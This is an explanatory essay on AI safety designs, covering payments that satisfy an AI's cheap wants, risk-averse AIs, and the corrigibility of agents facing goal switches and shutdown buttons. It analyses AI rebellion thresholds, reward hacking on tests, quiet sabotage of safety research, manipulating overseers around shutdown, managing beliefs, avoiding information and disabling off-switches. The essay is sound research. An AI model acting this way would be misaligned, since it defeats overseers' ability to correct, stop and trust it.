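Heitzig last posted in the series on aspiration-based designs in July 2024. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) takes a different approach, in which the AI tries to increase people's power to achieve their own goals. The AI estimates how many possible goals each person could achieve, and how reliably, without trying to find out what anyone wants. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit of power, but under one natural setting of the formula, someone who can only choose between two coin tosses has none.

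Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive much of this measure from a list of desirable properties. One is that moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one should count as an improvement. They combine people's power as

> aggregate power = −log₂ (sum over people of 2^(−ξ × that person's power))

where ξ sets how strongly the measure favours the least powerful. With ξ = 1, two people with 5 bits each have an aggregate power of 4. If one has 9 bits and the other 1, the total number of bits is the same, but aggregate power is only about 1. It would stay below 1 however much power the stronger person gained.

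The AI then softly maximizes a long-term version of this measure. When the results of its actions are certain, each extra bit of long-term power makes an action 2^β times as likely. If the AI has two actions and one is better by one bit, it chooses the better one 80% of the time with β = 2 and 99.9% of the time with β = 10. The 2025 paper keeps β finite partly to avoid the risks of over-optimization.

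This differs considerably from aiming at a target range. Under SatisfIA's working hypotheses, an advanced AI must not maximize a function of the state of the world, and long-term human power is such a function. The AI now treats more human power as always better, and only β limits how hard it pushes. If it overestimates what people can achieve in some situation, it will tend to steer towards that situation, and the objective has no upper limit to rule out estimates that are too high. The two approaches could be compatible, since an AI could use human power as a safety criterion when choosing among plans that meet a target range.

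## The case for satisfying limited wants

Satiation changes what an agent can gain by rebelling, while the designs so far all change how it makes choices. If training gives an AI limited wants that its developers never intended, the developers may be able to keep it cooperative by satisfying those wants.

Alex Mallen argues for satisfying an AI's limited wants in *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, a 2026 post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research. Mallen compares these wants to hunger, which good people feel even though it isn't a virtuous motive. Nearly anyone would lie or steal if they couldn't eat otherwise, so most stable societies give people honest ways to get food. Similarly, an AI that can get what it wants honestly has less reason to undermine its developers.

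### Cheap and costly wants

A high score is the main candidate for a want that developers could easily satisfy. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, current AIs often cheat to score well, for example by writing the expected test results directly into a program, and they increasingly misbehave as if they wanted to do well in training and evaluations. If an AI only wants a high score from a grader, developers can provide one using almost no resources.

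An AI might instead want reinforcement, in which developers adjust the model to make the rewarded behaviour more likely. Developers could satisfy this want by calculating the adjustment without ever using the adjusted model. A footnote in *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences*, the copy of Mallen's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that doing this for every output would raise the cost of running the AI by about 70%.

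Satisfying some very similar wants has serious drawbacks. If the AI cares whether the adjusted model does the company's most important work, developers can satisfy that want only by giving the AI real influence. Providing reward also has serious drawbacks if the AI values it as a step towards long-term power. Wants about distant places or the far future are hard to grant because developers have little control over what happens there.

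### Finding the payment

Mallen would find the right payment by experiment:

1. Take a task like the ones the AI will do in ordinary use.
2. Choose a neutral outcome, such as no payment, for the AI to get if developers catch it working against them.
3. Offer the AI a choice between a sure payment and a gamble. The gamble gives a 0.99 chance of the cheap outcome it wants most, and otherwise the neutral outcome.
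4. Adjust the sure payment until the AI is roughly indifferent.
5. Repeat this for other tasks. In ordinary use, make the payment as long as the AI appears to cooperate.

Developers must run the experiments honestly, giving the AI what it chooses. The experiments therefore don't work for a want such as permanent storage of the model, because developers can't store it for one task and delete it for the next. An AI might also prefer the gamble to any guaranteed reward. The forum copy suggests rewarding such an AI with a gamble instead. Its chance of the best outcome developers can easily provide would be 0.99 plus 0.01 times its score on the task, so a score of 0.5 would give it a 0.995 chance.

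To see what the payment achieves, give the neutral outcome a value of 0 and the best cheap outcome a value of 1. The sure payment is then worth 0.99 to the AI. Let t be the AI's trust in the developers, meaning the probability it assigns to receiving the payment if it cooperates, and let p be its estimate of the chance that a rebellion would succeed. If all its unintended wants are cheap, then

> value of cooperating = 0.99 × t
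>
> value of rebelling = p
>
> so rebelling pays only if p > 0.99 × t

Without any payment, cooperating would be worth 0, and even a small chance of success would make rebellion worthwhile. The chance of success that the AI needs depends on its trust and on the size of the payment:

| Trust in the developers | Payment worth 0.9 | Payment worth 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.891 |
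| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.495 |

Trust matters more than generosity here. At a trust of 0.5, raising the value of the payment from 0.9 to 0.99 adds less than five percentage points to the chance the AI needs. Raising trust from 0.5 to 0.9 adds about 40 points.

Developers may find it hard to earn an AI's trust. They control nearly everything it sees, so it has reason to doubt any evidence that they kept earlier promises. It may also expect them to stop satisfying its wants once they no longer need its cooperation.

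The condition uses the AI's own estimate of p, which could be far too high. An AI whose trust is 0.9 will rebel if it believes its chance of success is 0.95, and if the real chance is 0.3, it will probably fail. Mallen points out that the experiments use artificial lotteries, and an AI may treat those differently from uncertainty about its own abilities.

An AI whose wants take few resources to satisfy still values extra certainty, as the capped maximizer does. Once it becomes almost certain that it could take control, it has reason to do so just to secure its score, like Bostrom's AI that keeps guarding its reward signal. Mallen accepts that satisfying an AI's wants will not restrain one vastly more powerful than humanity, and mainly recommends the approach for earlier systems.

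### A small trial with Claude Opus 4.6

Mallen tried a version of the procedure on Claude Opus 4.6, a language model made by Anthropic, after giving it a draft of the proposal. The task was to explain the Stamp Act's role in the American Revolution. The model could choose either a $50 donation to a charity, plus $5 for good work, or a 90% chance of getting whatever cheap thing it wanted most.

In one sample, the model chose the donation but said it didn't think it had preferences of the kind the draft described. Mallen had mistakenly made the donation at least as good as anything the gamble could provide, so we can learn very little from this choice. In the other sample, where the mistake had been corrected, the model refused to choose, saying that picking a charity would just be imitating what a helpful AI would say.

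Mallen isn't sure how far to believe these denials. In the second sample, a summary of the model's reasoning denied that it was a "reward-seeker that secretly wants a number to go up", which suggests that the model may have treated such wants as something to disown. Two answers to a history question aren't enough to show whether the denials are true. Mallen thinks the biggest current obstacle to the proposal is finding out which easily satisfied wants an AI has.

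### When the cheap wants are met

The main danger is that the AI may switch goals. Suppose that 90% of its motivation is an easily satisfied want for reward and 10% is an ambition for long-term power. Once developers satisfy the want for reward, the AI acts mostly on the ambition. Satiation then produces something like the live switch, but to a secondary goal that nobody chose.

The forum copy rates three simplified cases:

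| The AI's motives | Is satiation a good idea? |
|---|---|
| Only reward | Probably good |
| 90% reward, 10% long-term power | Probably bad |
| 90% reward, 10% being helpful, harmless and honest | Plausibly very good, if it improves safety and strategy work |

It says that in the second case the AI would probably act much like one that wanted only power. Mallen replies that the easily satisfied want still matters, because the AI will try hard not to lose what it is given to satisfy that want, whereas a wholly ambitious AI would have less to lose.

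The reply works better for open rebellion than for quiet sabotage. Suppose the AI gives its score a weight of 0.9 and its ambition a weight of 0.1, adds the two, and would fully satisfy both by rebelling successfully. If it trusts the developers completely, cooperating is worth 0.9 × 0.99, so it rebels only if its chance of success is above 0.891. Now suppose it can do a piece of safety research badly, in a way that advances its ambition by 0.2 and lowers its score by 0.2. Before satiation, it would gain 0.02 and lose 0.18, so it does the work properly. If it expects the same payment either way, it would still gain the 0.02 but lose nothing, so it does the work badly.

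Mallen therefore wants developers to be fairly confident that nearly all of an AI's unintended wants are easy to satisfy, which is harder to establish than that some of them are. Even if the AI is slightly ambitious, Mallen thinks it could be worth satisfying the limited wants of some copies that do safety research, if that makes them cheat less. The benefit might outweigh the risk of sabotage while the AI is still too weak to take over.

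Satiation may also make an AI less useful. A hungry dog works harder for its trainer as long as obedience is the best way to get food. If the dog is out of sight or finds a spilled bag of food, hunger makes it less obedient. Similarly, wanting reward may keep an AI trying after its program has failed ten times if the task is easy to check, but on tasks that are hard to check, the same want gives it a reason to produce work that only looks good.

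A pure maximizer of reward should in theory work as hard for the last 0.01 of its reward as for the whole amount. If satiation makes an AI lazy, Mallen takes that as evidence that it doesn't pursue reward single-mindedly enough to take over in order to get it. More training might restore its effort, but could also leave it dissatisfied with any reward that is easy to provide. *Early stage empirical work on spillway motivations* describes a more deliberate version, in which developers train a model to want score, a desire that is easy to satisfy, and later tell it that its score is always 1.

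### Making extra resources worth less

In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose preparing for such deals during training. Developers would still try to give the AI good goals, but they would also train it to value each extra dollar or unit of computing power less than the one before, so that an AI with bad goals would accept a modest payment.

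Such an AI would choose a sure $40 over a coin flip between $100 and nothing. A risk-neutral AI, which values resources in proportion to their amount, values the coin flip at $50 and takes it. Thornley and MacAskill recommend aiming for a utility function of this form, where w is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of future payments:

> u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

The sure $40 has a utility of about 0.330, and the coin flip has an expected utility of about 0.316. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) train language models to choose this way in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*. They calculate that the coin flip is worth about $38 to such an agent.

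The difference becomes enormous when the prize is the universe. Suppose that an AI gives rebellion a 50% chance of success and gives the developers a 51% chance of keeping their promise, and that failure or a broken promise leaves it with nothing. A risk-neutral AI would cooperate only for more than 98% of the universe. For the risk-averse AI, Thornley and MacAskill calculate that $394 is enough. In general, the payment has to exceed

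> 100 × ln(t / (t − p))

where t is the AI's trust and p is its estimated chance of a successful rebellion. This gives:

| Trust | Chance of successful rebellion | Payment needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.50 | $394 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | $82 |
| 0.9 | 0.89 | $450 |
| 0.9 | 0.8999 | $911 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 or more | No payment is enough |

The $394 is the total present value of the payments, equivalent to a wage of about 10 cents a day if the AI discounts the future at 10% a year. Thornley and MacAskill recommend paying much more, partly to allow for errors and partly because AIs may deserve it.

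This is nearly the same deal as Mallen's. A payment of $461 has a utility of 0.99, and the AI then rebels only if p exceeds 0.99 × t. The two proposals differ in what the AI receives. Thornley and MacAskill considered paying in points, which would be cheaper, but an AI that cared about points might also care about paperclips and rebel to make more of them. An AI paid in money can spend it on paperclips or almost anything else it wants.

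This utility function was chosen partly because it never rises above 1, so no prize is large enough to justify every risk. The AI also doesn't become more willing to take risks as it gets richer. If it has wealth w and gains x, its utility falls short of 1 by e^(−0.01(w + x)), which equals e^(−0.01w) × e^(−0.01x). Existing wealth therefore multiplies every option's expected shortfall by the same factor and leaves the ranking unchanged, so developers can tell which choice to reward without knowing how much the AI thinks it owns.

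The coefficient of 0.01 can vary a great deal. If it were 0.000001, the $394 would become $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, which could still be worth paying for the work of a very capable AI. If it were as high as 0.1, however, the AI would rather steal $10 with 99% certainty than take a 51% chance of receiving $394 honestly.

### Objections to risk-averse AIs

One objection is that paying an AI could help it rebel. Thornley and MacAskill reply that the payments would add very little to the power that capable AIs will have anyway. They compare them to a dictator's gifts of expensive wine to his generals, which hardly make a coup easier but may make the generals less inclined to attempt one. Another risk is that rivals could try to offer the AI more or threaten it.

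One critic objects that useful work, such as helping to run a company, often requires an AI to take risks. The reply is that the AI only has to be cautious with its own money. Hedge fund traders are usually risk-averse about their own wealth, and funds design traders' bonuses to encourage bolder trades with the fund's money.

The separation is harder to maintain if the AI cares directly about the world. Suppose resources convert into human welfare at a constant rate, so the AI is equally risk-averse about welfare. Its utility function has an upper limit but no lower one. A loss of 2,000 units has a utility of about −485 million, so even a one-in-100-million chance of it outweighs any possible gain. The AI might therefore refuse a very beneficial instruction because of a tiny risk of such a loss.

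Payment helps if the AI can use it to soften a disaster. If the AI thinks it has a 90% chance of receiving and spending the money in a disaster, it will follow instructions that make disaster about ten times as likely. It would need a 99.9% chance to accept a thousandfold increase. Thornley and MacAskill concede that this doesn't fully solve the problem and advise against combining this kind of risk aversion with an unconstrained goal of maximizing welfare.

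Fear of disaster could also give an AI a reason to rebel. In one example, there is a 20% chance of a disaster that a successful rebellion would prevent. A rebellion with even odds of success cuts that chance to 10%. Cooperating leaves it at 20%, but the AI receives its payment in 10.2 of those 20 percentage points, so only 9.8 are disasters without payment. The payment of 394 units makes a disaster about 50 times less bad for the AI, so it still slightly prefers to cooperate. A larger payment would strengthen that preference.

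Hard-to-check work is also a problem here. A critic says developers can buy only work as good as they can measure, and an AI might earn more by telling them what they want to hear. Thornley and MacAskill would pay a basic wage for cooperation and add a bonus once people can judge the work. If that takes five years, the $394 becomes about $633. This gives the AI a reason to do good work, provided it expects people to still be around, able to judge the work correctly, and willing to pay.

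A reader of Forethought's newsletter worries that cautious AIs would give no warning, since they would rebel only when nobody could stop them. The reply is that developers could pay a misaligned AI to reveal its goals, which would provide similar evidence without the damage. Another critic thinks people would take a failed takeover much more seriously than a confession that an AI was paid to make in a laboratory. That may be right, but relying on failed takeovers for warning also means risking a successful one.

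An AI might also give up its risk aversion on reflection, since preferring a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe looks foolish. Thornley and MacAskill agree that this preference seems unwise, but they don't consider it inconsistent. The AI still maximizes expected utility, so nobody can exploit it through a series of trades that each look good to it. An AI with this utility function refuses a favourable bet even when offered a hundred of them, whereas many risk-averse people would refuse one but accept a hundred because the results tend to average out.

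The most serious doubt is whether training would work. Developers can train with gambles over small sums but can't safely offer an AI a real chance to take over the world. An AI that already has ambitious goals could also pretend to be risk-averse. Thornley and MacAskill are cautiously optimistic because many kinds of preferences would suffice. An AI could still want paperclips, for example, provided it wants them in a way that makes modest, likely payments attractive. They present risk aversion as a backup in case developers fail to give the AI good goals, so it would be worth having even if it worked only some of the time.

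### A smooth curve and a sharp threshold

A sharp threshold on wealth could also make an AI content with a modest payment. Suppose that its utility is 1 if it has at least $394 and 0 otherwise. Compare what it gains from extra money with what an AI with the smooth curve gains:

| Change in wealth | Gain with the sharp threshold | Gain with the smooth curve |
|---|---|---|
| $0 to $200 | 0 | 0.865 |
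| $200 to $394 | 1 | 0.116 |
| $394 to $1,000 | 0 | 0.019 |
| $1,000 to the whole universe | 0 | 0.00005 |

The smooth curve is safer if developers misjudge the payment. An AI with the sharp threshold gets no utility from $393, so it would give that up for a 1% chance of $394. An AI with the smooth curve would keep the $393, which already gives it 98% of its maximum utility.

Above the threshold, the sharp version has the advantage, because an AI that is certain to keep $394 gains nothing from more money. With the smooth curve, more money always has some value, so even an AI that is certain to keep $1,000 would rebel if its chance of failure were below about one in 22,000.

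Neither curve stops an AI from seeking more certainty. Another reader of Forethought's newsletter suggests that diminishing returns would prevent an AI from using up the world's resources to check that it had finished a task. Diminishing returns would make the AI value owning those resources less, but it could still want to use them to become more certain. If it has a 0.96 chance of receiving a large payment and a 0.99 chance of taking control, it prefers to take control under either curve.

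A probability threshold can remove that incentive. A constrained agent with θ = 0.95 and a secondary goal of using few resources would accept the 0.96 chance of payment, because both options meet the threshold and cooperating uses fewer resources. But developers would have to build that rule into the agent, while Mallen's proposal is for AIs that already have unintended wants.

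## Does the agent accept its own switch of goals?

Suppose an agent with a live switch has a threshold of 0.9. If the switch works, the agent turns to saving resources when its estimate reaches 0.9, and the car ends up pink with probability 0.90. If the agent disables the switch and keeps working, it can raise that probability to 0.99. Until the switch happens, the agent cares only about the car, so it prefers to disable the switch. It would do so even at a 9% risk of ruining the whole job, since 0.91 × 0.99 is still slightly more than 0.90.

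Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes the same problem using the example of an off-switch. Adding a shutdown function to code that searches for ways to make paperclips doesn't change what the code searches for. If the code can predict how the function will affect the number of future paperclips and can rewrite itself, it will remove the function and may try to hide the change.

### Which agents resist

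Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, compare three kinds of agent that can rewrite their own goals at every step. Applied to the live switch, their results give:

| Agent | How it judges the future | What it does about the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By whatever goal it will have at the time | Prefers to replace both goals with one that is always satisfied |
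| Ignorant | By its present goal, without seeing that a changed agent would act differently | Has no preference between keeping it and removing it |
| Realistic | By its present goal, knowing that a changed agent would act differently | Removes it |

Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess program that discovers a bug through which it can set its own utility to 1 forever. A hedonistic agent uses the bug, but a realistic agent doesn't, because its future self would no longer try to win at chess. They prove that if a realistic agent starts with the best policy for its original goal, every policy it actually adopts later is also best for that goal. This rules out a policy that stops at a 0.90 probability of success when 0.99 is available.

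A designer can't easily avoid the problem by building a hedonistic or ignorant agent instead. The hedonistic agent may end up caring only about its own survival, and the ignorant agent may damage its own hardware because it doesn't see why that matters. Of the three, only the realistic agent reliably does its job, but it resists the switch of goals.

The model assumes that the agent can change itself in any way at any time and knows the effect of each change, which overstates a real agent's abilities. It covers only changes the agent makes to itself. Everitt and colleagues also claim, without a separate theorem, that a realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct a badly specified goal.

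An agent that can't edit its code could still work around the switch. Suppose the switch depends on the chance of success if the agent stops now. The agent could connect ten improvements to a single button and press it while its estimate is still 0.85. The estimate would then jump to 0.99, and the switch would come too late to prevent any of the improvements.

### One ranking from start to finish

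A constrained agent ranks complete plans by a single rule, so it has no later change of goal to resist. But if it applies the rule again partway through its plan, it can come to disagree with that plan.

Suppose θ = 0.9, and a task is easy with probability 0.8 and hard otherwise. An easy task takes one unit of resources and always succeeds. On a hard task, a cheap effort of one unit succeeds half the time, and a costly effort of 100 units succeeds 95% of the time. If the agent doesn't randomize, it has two plans to consider:

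| Plan | Success if easy | Success if hard | Overall success | Average resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap effort if hard | 1 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Costly effort if hard | 1 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 20.8 |

Both plans pass, so the agent chooses the low-effort one. If the task then turns out to be hard, low effort has only a 0.5 chance of success, so an agent that applies the rule again would reject it and switch to high effort. The agent can foresee this at the start. Reconsidering would use 19.8 more units on average, so the agent again has an incentive to tamper, this time by preventing its later self from reconsidering.

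Operations researchers know this problem from constrained Markov decision processes, which model step-by-step choice with a limit on some average quantity. Without such a limit, the rest of an optimal plan is still optimal from any point the plan reaches, a property called Bellman's principle of optimality. Haviv's *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) shows that the principle can fail when there is a limit, even if there is only one optimal plan.

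*On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) works through Haviv's example, in which a system may spend an average of at most 12.5% of its time in bad states. With probability 1/2, the system enters a part it can't leave, where it spends 20% of its time in bad states. Otherwise it reaches a choice between action *a*, which earns $10 per step, and action *b*, which earns $20 per step but puts it in bad states 10% of the time. When the whole plan is evaluated at the start, *b* breaks the limit, because the average of 20% and 10% is 15%. Once the system has reached the choice, however, *b* looks better, because it earns more and its 10% is within the limit.

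Chong and colleagues restore a form of Bellman's principle by carrying forward whatever remains of the limit. The unlucky half of cases uses up so much of the 12.5% that only 5% is left at the point of choice, which still rules out *b*. In the painting task, the overall 0.9 is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5, so the agent carries a threshold of 0.5 into the hard case. The smaller effort meets that threshold, so the agent has no reason to change its plan. Chow and Pavone (2015), in *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*, generalize this method by treating the remaining allowance as part of the agent's current situation. SatisfIA's agents also pass a target from state to state.

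The drawback is that the agent's effort depends on things that can no longer happen, as with the jammed spray gun. If hard tasks came up only 10% of the time, the agent could do nothing about them and still pass.

Chong and colleagues make the same point with a lottery. A person plays the lottery and wants to limit the overall chance of going broke before retirement. If the chance of winning is below one in 11, the best plan under this limit is to squander any winnings, because going broke in such an unlikely case adds little to the overall chance.

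A limit on variance, which one of Armstrong's commenters suggested for range-targeting agents, can even make an agent raise its own costs on purpose. In an example from Chow and Pavone, the first stage of a job has a cost of 0 or 10 with equal odds, and the second stage can have a cost of 10 whatever happened in the first. The total is then 10 or 20, with a variance of 25. Under a stricter limit, an agent whose first stage had no cost chooses a cost of 20 in the second, so that the total is always 20.

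Haviv proposes applying the limit to every possible course of events instead of to the average. In the painting task, the agent would then have to make the demanding effort whenever the task was hard. But in Haviv's example no plan would be acceptable, because the system has a 50% chance of ending up where 20% of its time is bad, whatever the agent does. Chong and colleagues would therefore apply limits only to what the agent's decisions can affect, which allows *b*.

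Replacing the threshold with a fixed value for success also removes the inconsistency. On a hard task, the larger effort adds 0.45 to the probability of success and takes 99 more units. If the agent values success at between 2 and 220 units, it prefers the smaller effort both at the start and when the task turns out to be hard. But the designer then has to find a suitable value, and one attraction of a threshold was that it avoided this.

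### Reaching the threshold by managing beliefs

A designer could try to make the agent welcome the switch by having it want the secondary goal all along. Suppose an agent cares only about saving resources, but a rule forbids it to stop work until its current belief in success reaches 0.9. This agent has no reason to disable the switch, but it wants to reach 0.9 with as few resources as possible, and improving the paintwork may not be the way to do that.

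An agent that believes the car will pass with probability 0.85 could get there by choosing its evidence. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) sets out the rule that limits how far this can go. Before seeing the evidence, the average of the beliefs that an agent might hold afterwards must equal its present belief. The agent therefore can't expect its belief to rise on average, but it can choose how the possible beliefs are spread out. If it reaches 0.9 with probability r, and otherwise falls no lower than 0, then

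> 0.9 × r ≤ 0.85
>
> r ≤ 0.85 / 0.9 ≈ 0.944

The agent can achieve this maximum with an inspection that passes every good paint job and 63% of bad ones. The inspection passes the car 94.4% of the time, which raises the agent's belief to exactly 0.9. The other 5.6% of the time, the agent learns the job is bad. A perfect inspection would pass the car only 85% of the time, so an agent that wants to stop prefers the worse inspection. The true chance that the paint job is good is 0.85 either way.

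In the comments on *Agents that don't become maximisers*, Armstrong calls this playing on the variance. His example is an agent that wants its belief in some claim to be between 0.4 and 0.6, and that has access to a videotape showing whether the claim is true. If the belief is already in range, the agent shouldn't watch the tape. If the belief is 0.3, the agent could get "an idiot" to watch the tape and describe it vaguely, which might move the belief into range.

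A commenter suggested that the agent could go further and make itself trust a biased news source. Armstrong replied that the agent would have to make this decision while it was still unbiased, so it couldn't expect to gain. This reply works if the agent judges its options by its present beliefs about the outcome, but not if a rule checks the agent's *later* belief, because the agent could edit that belief to 0.9. The limit of 0.944 applies only to an agent that updates its beliefs honestly.

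Neither of the other designs has this incentive. A constrained agent averages over all possible inspection results before it chooses a plan, so the plan's probability of success is only 0.944 × 0.9, or 0.85. The plan would meet the threshold only if the agent also repaired the jobs that failed inspection, which could raise the true probability to about 0.906. An agent with a live switch cares only about the car at this stage, so it prefers the perfect inspection, which reveals every fault while the agent is still willing to fix it.

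An agent that wants the switch may also manipulate people to bring it about. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, study an agent with one goal for ordinary operation and another that takes over if its programmers press a shutdown button. They prove that the agent will make sacrifices to prevent the press if it values shutdown too little, and to cause the press if it values shutdown too much. In the second case, it might do harm so that the programmers press the button. *Shutdown seeking AI* (2024), which proposes agents whose goal is to be shut down, argues that this problem is less serious than it looks.

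### Avoiding news after the switch

Suppose the agent has reached a 0.9 probability of success and is saving resources when the customer offers a full inspection. The inspection has a 10% chance of revealing a fault, which would send the agent back to work. If repairs take 100 units of resources, accepting the inspection would use 10 units on average and bring the agent no benefit, so it declines. The customer would want the inspection, because the agent could then fix any fault it revealed.

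*Making Information More Valuable* (2022) notes that information is always valuable to a rational maximizer of expected utility, which can ignore anything that doesn't help. But information can have negative value for an agent that reapplies a threshold whenever it learns something. In the painting task, the agent uses one unit of effort if it must choose its effort before learning whether the task is hard. If it learns first and then reapplies the threshold, it uses 20.8 units on average, so it would spend up to 19.8 extra units of effort to remain ignorant.

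Blau found a similar result in *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis* (1974), using a standard method of planning under a probability constraint. In his example, a sample of information has negative expected value, and perfect information has an even lower value. Jagannathan later analysed such problems with a utility function and found that information no longer had negative value. According to *Response to “Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models”*, this doesn't refute Blau, because adding the utility function changes the problem.

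Armstrong points out that information can't hurt an agent that can modify itself beforehand, because it can arrange to ignore anything harmful. In the painting task, the agent could commit itself to the cheap plan. An agent that can't modify itself this way may want to forget things or avoid learning them. One of his commenters suggests that a range-targeting agent might even shut itself down once it is in range, which could be good if people want the agent to limit itself.

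An agent with a live switch that keeps receiving evidence can alternate between goals. At an estimate of 0.901 it saves resources, and at 0.899 it goes back to painting. Its own actions can cause the change. It might dismiss the guard watching the wet paint, see its estimate fall to 0.88, rehire the guard, and repeat this indefinitely. While saving resources, it also has a reason to sell its painting equipment so that it can't resume work, just as it earlier had a reason to disable the switch.

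Using two thresholds, as many thermostats do, would reduce the switching. The agent might stop at 0.95 and resume only if its estimate fell to 0.85. If evidence then arrived in many small pieces until the result was certain, the estimate would fall to 0.85 in a third of cases, because 1/3 × 0.85 + 2/3 × 1 = 0.95. A designer could instead forbid the agent to resume, but then it would ignore a fault that it could easily fix.

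### Tyler's stopping agents

Tyler is fairly optimistic that we can build a superintelligent machine that switches itself off at a set time, and sees stopping on request or after finishing a task as closely related problems. One difficulty is deciding what has to stop, because the agent may build other machines or hire contractors, both to get more done and to protect itself from attack, and these may continue the job after the agent is off. For example, an agent that expects to stop caring about the car at a probability of 0.9 could give painters a ten-year contract while it still cares.

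"Off" is also hard to define. An agent that has to stay off has a reason to prevent a restart, and Tyler mentions that it might destroy itself with a nuclear bomb.

Tyler also sees a dilemma about whether the agent should care what happens after it is off. An agent that cares has a reason to leave helpers behind, while one that doesn't has a reason to put off problems until after it is off. For example, an agent that values nothing after 2100 won't worry about what its waste does later. Tyler notes that the dilemma arises only if the agent has some idea of when it will turn off. An agent with a live switch does, because it calculates the estimate that triggers the switch.

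Tyler's main remedy is to put the agent into a quiescent state before switching it off. In this state, its utility depends on *not* doing what used to earn it utility, so it has a reason to call off its contractors. If nothing is happening when the agent is switched off, nothing should happen afterwards. Tyler also proposes that the agent treat machines it builds as parts of itself, and that people regularly switch it off and inspect it. Tyler expects these measures to be fairly effective but doesn't think they would remove all the risk.

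An agent that starts to care about the quiescent state only when it enters that state may already have given the painters a contract that nobody can cancel. It had good reason to do so, because such a contract makes a pink car more likely. A designer could make the agent care about the quiescent state from the start by using one utility function for the whole period. The agent would then weigh a better chance of a pink car against a quieter ending, and the designer would have to decide how much each is worth.

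### Compensating the agent for the switch

Another of Tyler's suggestions is to keep the utility of being off always equal to the expected utility of staying on. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, gives a formula for doing this. His example is an AI that people can blow up if it turns against them. Normally the AI would try to take control of the detonator, but it has no reason to if it is indifferent to the explosion. For each possible history up to the event, Armstrong adjusts the utility of the worlds in which the event happens:

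> adjusted utility = ordinary utility − average utility if the event happens + average utility if it doesn't

If the car has a 0.90 chance of success when the agent stops and 0.99 when it carries on, the adjustment adds 0.09 to the value of stopping, so the agent expects 0.99 either way. The designer doesn't need to understand the rest of the agent's utility function.

The formula compares worlds with the same history, so it needs an event whose outcome that history doesn't determine, and Armstrong recommends a quantum measurement. A live switch fails this requirement because the agent's history completely determines its estimate. When the estimate reaches 0.9, there are no worlds with the same history in which the switch stays off, so the calculation involves dividing zero by zero. The designer could avoid this by having a quantum device trigger the switch 99.9% of the time once the estimate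 reaches 0.9.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, extend the idea to an agent that goes on to pursue a different goal. Immediately after the change, the agent receives

> compensation = best expected reward from continuing with the old goal − expected reward from the new goal

If continuing is worth 0.99 and the new goal is worth 0.3, the compensation is 0.69 and the total is again 0.99. They prove that, if the change happens at a fixed time, the agent does what is best for the old goal until then and what is best for the new goal afterwards. The method should also work for a probability threshold if the compensation depends on the exact history at which the agent reaches it.

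The subtraction keeps the agent from preparing for its new goal at the expense of the old one. In one example, a robot at a concert is supposed to give wristbands to people old enough to drink, and later earns a reward for serving anyone who has one. Without compensation, it gives everyone a wristband so it can serve more drinks. With compensation, it gives them only to people who look old enough.

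Because of this protection of the old goal, an agent whose goal has a threshold works as if the switch will never happen. It buys materials and signs contracts to reach a 0.99 chance of success, although it will stop at 0.90. The compensation makes the agent tolerate the switch, but it doesn't stop the agent from wasting resources beforehand.

The agent also has no reason to protect the switch. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that is writing software for heavy machinery. The agent won't make the machinery obey the shutdown button if doing so would reduce the agent's ordinary utility even slightly, however much harm the machinery would cause after a shutdown. This is because the compensation rises by exactly as much as the expected utility of shutting down falls. According to Arbital, Yudkowsky and Fallenstein traced this to the minus sign in the formula. If the agent takes future changes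 in the compensation into account, it ignores the second goal completely. If it doesn't, it will disapprove of the compensation that its later self uses.

Soares and colleagues calculate the compensation from the agent's action alone, averaging over what it might observe afterwards. This gives the agent an incentive to "manage the news". In their example, a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent on heads and 0 on tails, so just watching the coin is worth 5. The agent does better, by its own estimate, if it builds a small arm that presses the shutdown button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only on heads, so the agent values both cases at 10.

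A threshold reverses the example, because the switch triggers when success looks likely. Suppose it triggers whenever the painting task turns out to be easy. The agent then judges its prospects only by the hard cases, where its best chance of success is 0.95. If it disconnects the switch, it also counts the easy cases, and its best chance rises to 0.99. This version of compensation therefore gives the agent a reason to disable the switch, which compensation was supposed to prevent.

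Compensation based on the exact history avoids that problem, but it still matters when the agent's expectation is measured. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers compensation equal to the utility an agent expects once it has reached its shutdown button. The agent may still gain by avoiding the button or by turning itself into an agent without one. The paper suggests basing the compensation on the utility the agent would expect if it avoided shutdown.

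Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge that their design is unstable, since an agent would neither gain nor lose by deleting the compensation. They suggest subtracting slightly less than the full value of the new goal. If the agent kept 1% of the value of a new goal worth 0.3, it would lose 0.003 by deleting the compensation. But it would also gain 0.003 by reaching the threshold, so it would have a slight incentive to get there by managing its beliefs.

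## Does the threshold survive self-modification and delegation?

A satisficer has no later change of goal to resist, but it could still drop its threshold by rewriting itself as a maximizer or by building one to pursue its goal. Stuart Armstrong argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) that we should expect this of any satisficer that can improve itself. He concluded that satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers unless someone programs in extremely good rules against it.

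### Armstrong's inequality

Armstrong starts by comparing a world that contains a maximizer of U with one that contains a satisficer of U:

> E(U | the agent is a maximizer) ≥ E(U | the agent is a satisficer)

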